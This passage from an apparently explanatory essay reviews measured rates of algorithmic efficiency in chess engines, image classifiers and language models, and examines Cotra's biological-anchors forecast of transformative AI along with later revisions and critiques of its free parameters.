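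Testing an old program on new hardware is harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against a current Stockfish on the same modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so Rebel could not be rated, and Hippke compared two versions of Stockfish instead. The 2013 version needed about 32 times as much computation to match the 2021 version, so the computation needed to play at the 2021 level halved about every 19 months. Over the same period, typical desktop processors became about eight times faster at running the program. Hippke tested only fast games, with 30 seconds or less per side, so the ratio might differ at tournament speed.

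Extra computation also improves a program's play less as the program gets stronger. When Stockfish 8 searched 17.5 million positions per move, halving the search lowered its rating by 14 points. At 8,500 positions per move, halving it lowered the rating by 335 points. An algorithmic improvement worth about 100 points therefore reduces the computation needed by a factor of 16 at the top of this range and by less than a factor of two at the bottom. Any estimate of how much more efficient chess software has become needs to specify the level of play.

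For the same reason, the share of progress due to algorithms doesn't measure how much less computation a fixed task needs. Hippke attributes 50 to 70 per cent of Stockfish's rating gain over those eight years to better software. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), a study of fields that include chess, Go and weather prediction, attributes 49 to 94 per cent of the improvement to computing power. These percentages are shares of the improvement in performance. The computation needed to reach a fixed level can fall greatly even where faster computers account for most of that improvement.

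The fall in computation needed to play also leaves out the computation used to find the better program. Stockfish's developers test changes by running thousands of fast games, which takes far more computation than a 1994 PC could supply. Christiano wanted to exclude opening books, endgame tables and learned rules if producing them took more computation than was affordable at the time. This matters even more in Go. A commenter on his proposal pointed out that KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on one processor core with almost no search, which older programs could not do on large clusters. KataGo's developers made this possible by using a great deal of computation to train its neural network.

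### Image recognition

For neural networks, most studies have measured the computation needed for training. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI published the best-known early result in 2020. They trained popular later designs to the same accuracy as AlexNet, which set the state of the art in image recognition in 2012. By 2019, the most efficient design needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet, which they reported as a halving about every 16 months.

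In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to the results of many image classifiers and found faster progress. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, gives their rate as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of 2.5), with an 80 per cent interval of 0.244 to 0.775 (a factor of 1.8 to 6).

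Hernandez and Brown's result is about 1.7 a year, just below that interval, possibly because of the accuracy level they held fixed. AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019, when engineers were designing networks for much higher accuracy. As with the chess programs, some of the improvement would show up only at the level the designers were aiming for.

### Language models

Chess and ImageNet each have one standard measure, but language models have changed so much that few tests can compare old ones with new ones. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used one of the oldest tests, which is how well a model predicts the next word of a text. They collected results for about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a formula of this kind:

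- prediction error = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

A model's effective parameter count is its actual count multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication, and effective data is defined the same way. The growth of these factors measures how much more efficiently later models used their parameters and data. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which other writers usually round to 3.

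Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that training became 22,000 times more efficient. Ho and his co-authors warn that they never observed a gain as large as 10,000 times in their data. They also say their results are not good evidence that a very small model with every modern improvement could match a much larger one.

A later study looked at a wider range of abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale of capability. This is possible because many models have taken several of the same tests, so the tests overlap enough to link models that never took the same one. They then assumed that

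- capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6 a year.

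That figure depends heavily on k. The original Llama family gives a factor of 5, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50. Ho and his colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9.

The highest rate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels on a capability index, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute required falls 16-fold a year. The fall is 60-fold in an average that gives more weight to the levels the author trusted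 most. For the following year, the author forecast a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by a researcher who worked on both of Ho's studies, reviews the published estimates, which range from factors of 1.1 to 300 a year. The author's own guess is a factor of 10, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

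### Why the rates disagree

The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. The 2024 study covers only the initial training of a model to predict text. MIRI's figure also includes later training, such as practice at reasoning step by step, which can greatly improve test scores without much effect on next-word prediction. Developers may also have tuned recent models to popular tests. If so, the compute needed for a given score falls faster than the compute needed for a given ability.

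Matching a capability is also easier than reaching it first, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it copied with 3 per cent of the training compute. The small model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the large one, so distillation can make a capability seem to need less compute than it took to create. Ho and Denain's team removed distilled models from their estimate, while MIRI drew its lines through whichever model used the least compute.

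Better training data may explain much of the rest. In a case summarised by the Epoch AI essay, the researcher Beren Millidge points out that developers have moved from unsorted web pages to carefully filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about. If efficiency had improved 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3's training would be about a million times more efficient than that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and machine-written data still found fast progress, so data may not be the whole explanation.

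The statistical models could also be biased. The 2024 study assumes that all developers publishing at the same time have equally good methods. Those with better methods may also train larger models, which makes it hard to tell whether the methods or the model size caused the better results. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

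Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the improvement by experiment. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations since 2012 and measured how much compute each one saved. Together, the changes they tested cut compute by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 they would get by multiplying the separate savings. Adding published estimates for three improvements they couldn't test well brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

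They found most of the missing improvement by looking at how the savings change with scale. Before 2017 the standard language model was the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. Transformers replaced it. At a modest level of accuracy, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, but at a higher level it needed 29 times less. Extending these curves to the size of a large training run in 2023 gives:

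- 352 (LSTM to early transformer) × 3.7 (a better balance between model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else they counted) = about 3,400.

Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The two largest factors both grow with the amount of compute, so a developer with a small budget would have gained much less. The extrapolation is very long, from models with at most 29 million parameters to a training run of about 10^22 FLOP, so a small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the result considerably.

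If savings grow with scale, there may be no single rate of progress, because the measured rate depends on which design is the baseline. If developers invent nothing new but train the same modern design with more compute each year, its advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year in Gundlach's extrapolation. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, so progress measured against that baseline is zero.

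*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scales, but suggests this may instead be because researchers expected more compute each year and so developed algorithms that work best at large scale. Christiano wanted to separate out this adaptation in chess. If it is the main cause, researchers limited to fixed hardware might have found other improvements. However, a survey described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

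The table compares the central rates.

| Source | Fixed level of performance | Fall in training compute per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1 times | 11 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition at various accuracies | 2.5 times | 9 months |
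| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction | 2.7 times | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined score on 38 tests | 6 times | 5 months |
| MIRI | Capability index, catching up | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 3 months |

If the cost of training falls by a factor of 2.1 each year, training will be about 40 times cheaper after five years. If it falls by a factor of 16 each year, training will be about a million times cheaper. Forecasts of when training will become affordable therefore depend heavily on which rate they use.

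### Savings at run time

Estimates of the brain's computation in FLOP/s measure what it takes to run a system, and a method that reduces training compute may not reduce the compute needed to run the trained system. Training a standard language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token of training text, while running it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token processed. If a new method gets the same result from half the training text, training compute halves and run-time compute stays the same. If it gets the same result with half the parameters and the same text, both halve.

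Most of the algorithmic progress in text prediction seems to have come from using data more efficiently. Ho and colleagues attributed the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3 to four causes. Better use of data accounted for 16.8 per cent and better use of parameters for only 2.1 per cent, while larger models and more data accounted for the rest. DistilBERT shows the same imbalance. Training it took about 33 times less compute than training BERT, but running it takes only about 1.7 times less, because it has 40 per cent fewer parameters.

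Some improvements raise run-time compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in initial training compute, but these models use more computation for each answer.

There are fewer measurements of run-time savings, but the savings can be large. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to classify a picture as accurately as AlexNet fell 18-fold in five years, halving about every 15 months, which is close to the rate they found for training. An estimate of the brain's computation scaled up from such a classifier would have fallen by the same factor. The Stockfish results are also run-time savings, as is the nearly 2,000-fold difference between Beniaguev's network and the smallest of Spieler's models of the same neuron.

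Better training can also improve a network without changing its size. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits. He kept its size but used modern training methods, and the rebuilt network made 60 per cent fewer errors. Better training may also eliminate some of the errors that image classifiers make and people don't.

Epoch AI compares two language models, GPT-3 from 2020 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The two models took about the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters for every token, while gpt-oss-20b uses about 3.6 billion, so gpt-oss-20b needs nearly 50 times less compute per token at run time. But gpt-oss-20b can also reason before it answers, which takes extra tokens. If it writes 50 tokens for each one that GPT-3 would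 write, the two need about the same compute per answer.

### Where the savings stop

The computation a task requires can't keep halving forever, but past rates don't show where the decline will stop. Older fields of computing give some idea of how progress slows. In linear programming, which finds the best way to allocate limited resources, one review found that better algorithms gave speed-ups of more than 1,000-fold between 1988 and 1995. Another found only a 9-fold speed-up between about 2001 and 2020. The reviews used different problems, so the slowdown may be smaller than it looks. Ho and colleagues also describe a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, which found that many had stagnated while others had improved enormously.

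Hippke expected chess to reach such a limit on slow machines. Stockfish's rating drops sharply when it can search only a few thousand positions, and he guessed that future improvements on old hardware would be less than a thousandfold. Memory can also set a limit, since a large neural network may not fit on an old computer.

Steven Byrnes, who researches how an AI that learns like a brain might work, argued in 2023 that a single high-end gaming PC would probably be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed. He reasoned that a programmer who understood the brain's learning methods could implement them directly with the arithmetic that chips do well. The program would not have to imitate neurons, whose complexity may come largely from the difficulty of building a computer out of cells.

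A gaming PC of that kind performs roughly 10^14 FLOP/s, about as much as a V100 and well inside Carlsmith's range for the brain. Memory is a bigger problem, because the best consumer graphics card of early 2023 held 24 gigabytes, and one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take about 4,000 times as much. Byrnes's estimate therefore requires that a person's knowledge fit in far less space than one byte per synapse. Some of the difference could be redundancy, and a PC can keep rarely used facts on a disk, but nobody has measured how far a brain's contents can be compressed. His argument also depends on learning methods that no one has worked out.

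Christiano expects the brain to be close to the most efficient possible method for some tasks, which points towards a higher limit. The chess results aren't evidence against this, because chess, like multiplication, is not a task the brain evolved to do. Recognising objects or controlling the body in a changing environment would be a better test.

Image classifiers are the closest we have to such a test. If the brain's visual methods are nearly optimal, the computation needed to match human vision should eventually level off near the amount the brain uses. The 18-fold fall doesn't show whether this will happen, because AlexNet was a first attempt and classifiers do only a small part of what human vision does.

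A computer that can do everything a person can must have enough computing power for the most demanding task, so large savings on chess or translation don't reduce the total if another task still needs most of the brain's computing power. One such task is enough for Christiano to be right about the limit, while Byrnes is right only if every task needs little computation. Both could be right if the brain does the equivalent of only 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s of useful work, because its methods could then be nearly optimal and still run on a gaming PC.

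## From running a human-level system to training one

Moravec and Kurzweil compared their estimates of the brain's computing power directly with the speed of affordable computers. Developers now build AI systems by training them, so later forecasters have asked when someone will be able to afford the training.

Cotra (2020) developed the best-known method for answering this in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Transformative AI (TAI) here means a single trained model whose copies could raise world economic growth from roughly 3 per cent a year to 30 per cent. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020, and then when that much compute would become affordable.

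Estimating the training compute was harder because nobody had trained a model like this. Cotra used quantities from biology, which she called biological anchors, as guesses. She turned them into six hypotheses, each with its own probability distribution, and weighted each hypothesis by how plausible she found it.

### A lifetime and the whole of evolution

The simplest anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. Cotra took 10^15 FLOP/s as her central figure for the brain and assumed that people need about 32 years, or a billion seconds, to reach their most productive age:

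- 10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

This was only ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft*. Cotra doubted that it would be enough and set the median for this hypothesis a thousand times higher, at 10^27, a choice she called somewhat arbitrary. She doubted it partly because AI systems learn from far more experience than people do. A person would need about a hundred lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, and AlphaStar trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of play.

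She also compared a lifetime's computation to a manufacturing cost. In a brief survey by Paul Christiano, human technologies tended to be 1,000 to 100,000 times worse than their natural counterparts in manufacturing cost, but only 10 to 1,000 times worse in energy use. Babies may also be born with useful assumptions about faces, objects or language that a model would have to learn.

Cotra then reasoned that if a transformative model needed little more compute than AlphaStar, some company would probably have trained one already. She ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10^27. This raised the median for the lifetime hypothesis to 10^28 FLOP, ten thousand times the raw anchor.

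The highest anchor is the computation of every nervous system since neurons first appeared, about 600 million years ago. Most animals have been tiny, so Cotra used a nematode, a small worm, as the average:

- 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s each = 10^25 FLOP/s.
- 10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

Evolution was probably an inefficient way to search for intelligence. The number of animals alive at any time depended on what their surroundings could support, and which of them left offspring was often a matter of luck. By the evolution anchor's count, AlphaStar's training amounts to a hundredth of a second of evolution, so AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. But the count includes only neurons, and simulating the DNA of early animals might take more computation than simulating their few neurons. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors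 Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews criticisms of the anchor and proposes an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

### Anchors based on the size of the model

The other four hypotheses start from the model. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need about 10^16 FLOP/s to run at human speed. This is ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient than nature's. Training compute is then the product of three factors:

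- training compute = run-time compute × effective horizon length × number of data points

Effective horizon length is the amount of data a model must process, on average, before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person processes in a second. A person reads three or four words in that time. In next-word prediction, every word provides feedback, so the horizon is about a second. If a model is learning to run a company and the only feedback is whether the company succeeds, the horizon could be years.

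The number of data points depends on the number of parameters. Cotra expected about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model that runs on 10^16 FLOP/s would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain. From theory and from existing networks, she estimated that a model with P parameters needs roughly 1,700 × P^0.8 data points. With a horizon of one year, the calculation is:

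- 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 = about 6.5 × 10^14 data points.
- 10^16 FLOP/s × 3.2 × 10^7 seconds × 6.5 × 10^14 data points = about 2 × 10^38 FLOP.

Her published median for long horizons is 10^38. She combined probability distributions instead of single values, so a calculation like this can differ from her medians by a factor of ten or more.

The genome anchor uses the same run-time compute and horizons of 1 to 32 years, but only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. Evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, and engineers might be able to do something similar. Cotra was sceptical, because each parameter would have to be used in more than ten million operations a second, and nobody had a design that did this.

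Cotra also tested the genome anchor by considering a model, somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, that could master an unfamiliar video game in an hour. Training it would have cost about $200 million in 2020 if the number of data points depends on the network's own parameters, but less than $3 million if it depends on the size of the genome. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn this way, which she took as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

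| Hypothesis | Basis | Median training compute, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain for 32 years, adjusted upwards | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as bytes in the genome, 1 to 32 years per data point | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
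| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis predicts | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra regarded the long-horizon hypothesis as a cautious default, and estimated an 80 per cent chance that the amount of computation it implies, or less, would be enough. She assumed in the last case in the table that no transformative model would arrive this century.

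### Two kinds of horizon

Effective horizon length, Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, is easy to confuse with a later measure, the task time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a finished model completes at a chosen success rate, such as 50 or 80 per cent. Effective horizon length describes a training problem, and forecasters need it to estimate training compute. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* discusses both measures and notes that their definitions differ.

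A model trained with short horizons may still be able to do long tasks. A game of *Dota* takes about twenty minutes, but OpenAI's program learned to beat people with a horizon of about two minutes, mainly because it was very good at short fights. Human trainers can also reward a promising first step without waiting for the final result, and developers can break a long decision into short pieces of reasoning.

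Cotra's main reason to expect long horizons was that a transformative model might have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person. Evolution selected animals for this ability over generations that lasted months or years, so it may take that long to tell which of two similar models learns better.

Real training would probably combine many horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. Cotra considered ten levels, from one second to a billion seconds, and assigned a fixed share of the data to the shortest level, the same share of the remainder to the next, and so on. If the share is 80 per cent, the average horizon is 15 minutes; if it is 20 per cent, the average is 4.4 years. The second mixture requires about 150,000 times as much training compute as the first, and Cotra had no measurement showing which was closer to the truth.

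In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander took METR's results to rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being transformative. But METR's results don't measure the effective horizon. If a model learns mostly from next-word prediction and can then do hours of work, short-horizon training has produced more ability than Cotra expected. Developers now also train models on longer tasks, so it's hard to say how much of the ability comes from each kind of training.

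### From compute to a date

To find out when each amount of compute would become affordable, Cotra projected three trends, which Epoch AI summarises:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy.
- Better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

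Multiplying these rates gives the growth in effective compute, which is physical compute adjusted for better algorithms. Cheaper hardware contributes a factor of 1.32 a year, higher spending 1.41, and better algorithms 1.26 to 1.41, so effective compute grows by a factor of 2.3 to 2.6 a year. If it did not reach any of the limits, it would grow about ten-billionfold between 2025 and 2050. Cotra expected spending to rise faster than this before 2025.

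Combining the trends with the weighted anchors gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and about 78 per cent by 2100. Cotra stated her median as 2050 because a round number suggests less precision. She thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI arriving very early, since it leaves out obstacles such as regulation. She also thought it understated the chance of arrival by later dates, because researchers will probably have found other ways to build such a system by then.

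In 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, mainly for reasons unrelated to the brain. She gave it a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and 35 per cent by 2036. She had decided that a model able to automate most of AI research would be enough, since it would soon lead to better models, and that short-horizon training might produce such a model. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

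### The anchors after six years

By published estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 20 times the raw lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP. Training xAI's Grok 4 (2025) took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 500 times the anchor. Neither model has had effects on the scale of Cotra's definition, and the world economy is not growing at 30 per cent a year. If 10^15 FLOP/s is about right for the brain, current training methods need far more computation than a child needs to reach an adult's abilities.

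These training runs don't show that the brain estimate is wrong. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, a lifetime's computation is 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4's training used only five times as much. They also don't show that 10^24 FLOP is too little for every possible method. A child's brain may learn with no more than that, although it starts with whatever evolution has built in.

Cotra did not expect the raw anchor to be enough, so her medians are a fairer test. Those medians assume 2020 algorithms, while Grok 4's developers had five more years of improvements, so the table converts Grok 4's compute to its 2020 equivalent at several published rates of algorithmic progress.

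| Fall in training compute per year | Gain over five years | Grok 4 in 2020-equivalent FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 41 times | 2 × 10^28 |
| 3 times | 243 times | 1.2 × 10^29 |
| 6 times | 7,800 times | 4 × 10^30 |
| 10 times | 100,000 times | 5 × 10^31 |

Grok 4's training compute exceeds the lifetime median of 10^28 at all four rates, and at the fastest rate it also exceeds the short-horizon median of 10^31. This counts against both hypotheses but doesn't refute them, since under each there is a 50 per cent chance that training requires more compute than the median. These runs hardly test the medium-horizon hypothesis, which has the largest weight, because its median is 600 times Grok 4's compute at the fastest rate and more than a million times at the slowest.

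Cotra's former colleague Holden Karnofsky offered a modest defense of the method in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If the anchors are only bounds, training runs since 2020 have raised the lower bound, the evolution anchor is still a rough upper bound, and the median date between them is the least reliable part of the forecast.

### Which inputs move the date

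GPT-3's training took about 10^23 FLOP, and the medium-horizon median is nearly twelve orders of magnitude higher. The time needed to close a gap like this is the number of orders of magnitude divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in effective compute. According to Alexander, Cotra assumed growth of 3.6 times a year, while Epoch AI's data show 10.7 times. He took these numbers from John Crox, who in 2025 assessed a later model based on Cotra's. The calculation is:

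- 12 ÷ log10(3.6) = 12 ÷ 0.556 = about 22 years.
- 12 ÷ log10(10.7) = 12 ÷ 1.03 = about 12 years.

The 3.6 figure may be higher than the rate Cotra assumed. Alexander also uses 3.6 for the measured growth in physical compute alone, which he multiplies by 3.0 for algorithmic progress to get 10.7. Cotra's long-run rates multiply to about 2.5. The table includes all three rates.

| Difference in the compute required | Years at 2.5× | Years at 3.6× | Years at 10.7× |
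|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 6 orders | 15 | 11 | 6 |
| 7 orders (short to long horizon) | 18 | 13 | 7 |
| 12 orders (GPT-3 to medium horizon) | 30 | 22 | 12 |
| 17 orders (raw lifetime to evolution) | 43 | 31 | 17 |

Starting from 2020, compute would grow by twelve orders of magnitude by 2050, 2042 or 2032, depending on the growth rate. The 2050 date is close to Cotra's median, although her forecast also includes the other anchors and the limits on each trend. Raising growth from 3.6 to 10.7 times a year moves the date from 2042 to 2032. At the slower rate, the compute required would have to fall by more than five orders of magnitude to bring the date forward as much.

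By the same arithmetic, a disagreement of six orders of magnitude about the brain's FLOP/s, which is wider than Carlsmith's main range, moves the date by only about 11 years at the slower of those two rates and 6 at the faster. This assumes that training compute rises in proportion to the brain's FLOP/s, as it does for the lifetime and genome anchors. For the neural network anchors, training compute rises as roughly the 1.8 power of the brain's FLOP/s, because a larger model needs both more computation per second and more data. Six orders of magnitude in the brain estimate then become 10.8 in training compute, which moves the date by about 19 years at the slower rate and 10 at the faster.

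In 2023, Tom Davidson published the model that Crox assessed. He added a feedback loop to Cotra's framework, in which AI systems speed up progress by taking over parts of AI research. This moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten reports that, in the model, it takes about three years to go from AI systems that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to systems that can do them all.

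Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, and only one of them concerned growth. The default version predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Updating the growth of effective compute with Epoch AI's data moved this to late 2034. Crox also stopped using biology to set the compute required:

- He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute.
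- He guessed that they could automate 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks.
- He kept Davidson's estimate that going from 1 to 100 per cent takes six more orders of magnitude.

This lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP and by itself moved the date to 2032. Both changes together moved it to late 2028, and the average across his scenarios was 2030.

Alexander attributes the 2030 result to the corrected growth rates and concludes that algorithmic progress was the decisive input. By Crox's figures, lowering the requirement moved the date by eight years and faster growth moved it by about six, so the requirement mattered at least as much. The new requirement is also less certain than the growth rates, because it depends on the guess of 2.5 per cent.

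Fast growth may also end before it closes the whole gap. Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude at 10.7 times a year would require physical compute to grow about three million times larger. Crox thought the recent pace could continue only until around 2030, after which a company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to train each new generation of models.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. She started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition and lengthened it, because she expected progress on a transformative task to be slower than on a narrow test. She also treated the halving times for prices and algorithms as fixed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, argued that this made the forecast overconfident. Using probability distributions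 for these rates instead would have put more weight on both early and late dates.

### Higher brain figures, or none

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used higher estimates of the brain's computation than Carlsmith's. They asked when AI would do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labour. They listed ten conditions, including new algorithms, cheap robots, far greater chip production and no disruptive war, and estimated the chance of each if the earlier ones were met. Multiplying these chances gave a 0.4 per cent probability that all ten would be met by 2043.

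The brain figures matter mainly for one condition, that the equivalent of a human worker costs less than $25 an hour to run. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave this a 16 per cent chance. If this condition were certain to be met, the product of all ten probabilities would rise only to 2.5 per cent, so their conclusion depends more on the other nine. Multiplying the probabilities gives too low a result if some conditions aren't necessary, or if meeting one makes the others more likely than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed.

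They were right, however, that the brain estimate affects the cost of running a system more than the cost of training it. A developer can train a model once and spread the expense over millions of copies, but every copy needs its own run-time compute. A larger budget can pay for an expensive training run, but only cheaper hardware and better algorithms make an hour of the system's work cheaper. At Cotra's rates, they lower the cost by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 a year. Raising the brain estimate by six orders of magnitude would then delay affordable human-level work by 22 to 27 years, even if algorithmic progress reduces run-time compute as fast as training compute.

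Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, estimates training compute without any figure for the brain. It starts from the finding that a language model's error in predicting text falls steadily as training compute grows. Some error is unavoidable because people's word choices are partly unpredictable. The excess above that minimum measures how easily an ideal judge could tell the model's text from a person's. If the excess is 0.001 nats of information per token, for example, a judge who wants odds of ten to one needs about 2,300 tokens (the natural logarithm of 10, divided by 0.001).

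With more training, the excess shrinks and the judge needs a longer text. Once she needs more text than a scientific paper contains, the model can write papers that she can't distinguish from a scientist's, so it can presumably do that part of the scientist's work. Real judges are less perceptive than ideal ones, so the method adjusts for the extra text they need. The result is meant as an upper bound, because a model can do a job well without writing exactly like a person.

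The Direct Approach replaces the brain estimate with two other uncertain inputs. The first is the chosen length of text that the model must be able to imitate, which affects the result much as effective horizon length affects Cotra's. The second is the curve relating error to compute, which has to hold far beyond the largest models used to fit it.

AI Futures Project estimates how long a METR task horizon an AI system would need to replace a company's programmers, and then how much effective compute would produce that horizon. The forecasters' guesses for the horizon were mostly in the range of months, but one forecaster allowed for as much as 1,200 years because he wasn't sure that success on METR's tests carries over to real projects.

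## Whether such models can be made to give any answer

Every estimate of the brain's computation, and every forecast built on one, contains free parameters, which are numbers the author had to choose because the evidence didn't determine them. Some critics argue that with enough free parameters and little data, a model of intelligence can yield whatever its author expects, so its output is no evidence about brains or machines. This can happen without dishonesty, because an author is more likely to recheck her inputs after getting an absurd answer than after getting a plausible one.

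The synapse formula is a good place to examine the charge because it has only three inputs. Researchers have published all the values used here:

- 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP per event = 10^13 FLOP/s.
- 10^15 synapses × 10 spikes per second × 1,000 FLOP per event = 10^19 FLOP/s.

The second answer is a million times the first. If computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 5.6 years, as in Sandberg and Bostrom's data, brain-scale hardware will become affordable about 34 years later if the second answer is right than if the first is.

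Most choices give an estimate in between. An author who can pick either number of synapses, a firing rate of 0.1, 1 or 10, and 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 FLOP per event has 24 combinations to choose from.

| Total for the brain | Combinations that give it |
|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 1 |
| 10^14 | 3 |
| 10^15 | 5 |
| 10^16 | 6 |
| 10^17 | 5 |
| 10^18 | 3 |
| 10^19 | 1 |

Two authors who picked their combinations at random would get totals within a factor of ten of each other about half the time, so a cluster of published totals around 10^16 is not much of a coincidence. An author who expects 10^16 can get it from six combinations, such as 10^15 × 0.1 × 100 or 10^14 × 10 × 10.

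But "any answer" is an exaggeration. No combination gives 10^8 or 10^30, and measurements can rule out some of the options. Lennie's energy argument suggests that the brain doesn't have enough energy for an average of 10 spikes a second, which lowers the top of the range to 10^18. The 1,000 FLOP per event comes from Kurzweil's upper bound for simulating a personality, and without it the range is Carlsmith's 10^13 to 10^17. How far the criticism holds depends on how much of an answer comes from measurement and how much from choice.

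### What a good fit is worth

Psychologists have argued about the same problem. For more than fifty years, experimenters supported mathematical theories by showing that the equations could fit their data, as Seth Roberts recalls in *Thorstein Veblen and Experimental Psychology*. *How persuasive is a good fit?* (Roberts and Pashler, 2000) called this a mistake. A good fit doesn't show which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data exclude those results, or whether the theory could have fitted any plausible outcome. For example, if a theory of memory can produce fast forgetting, slow forgetting or none, finding that people forget quickly doesn't support the theory.

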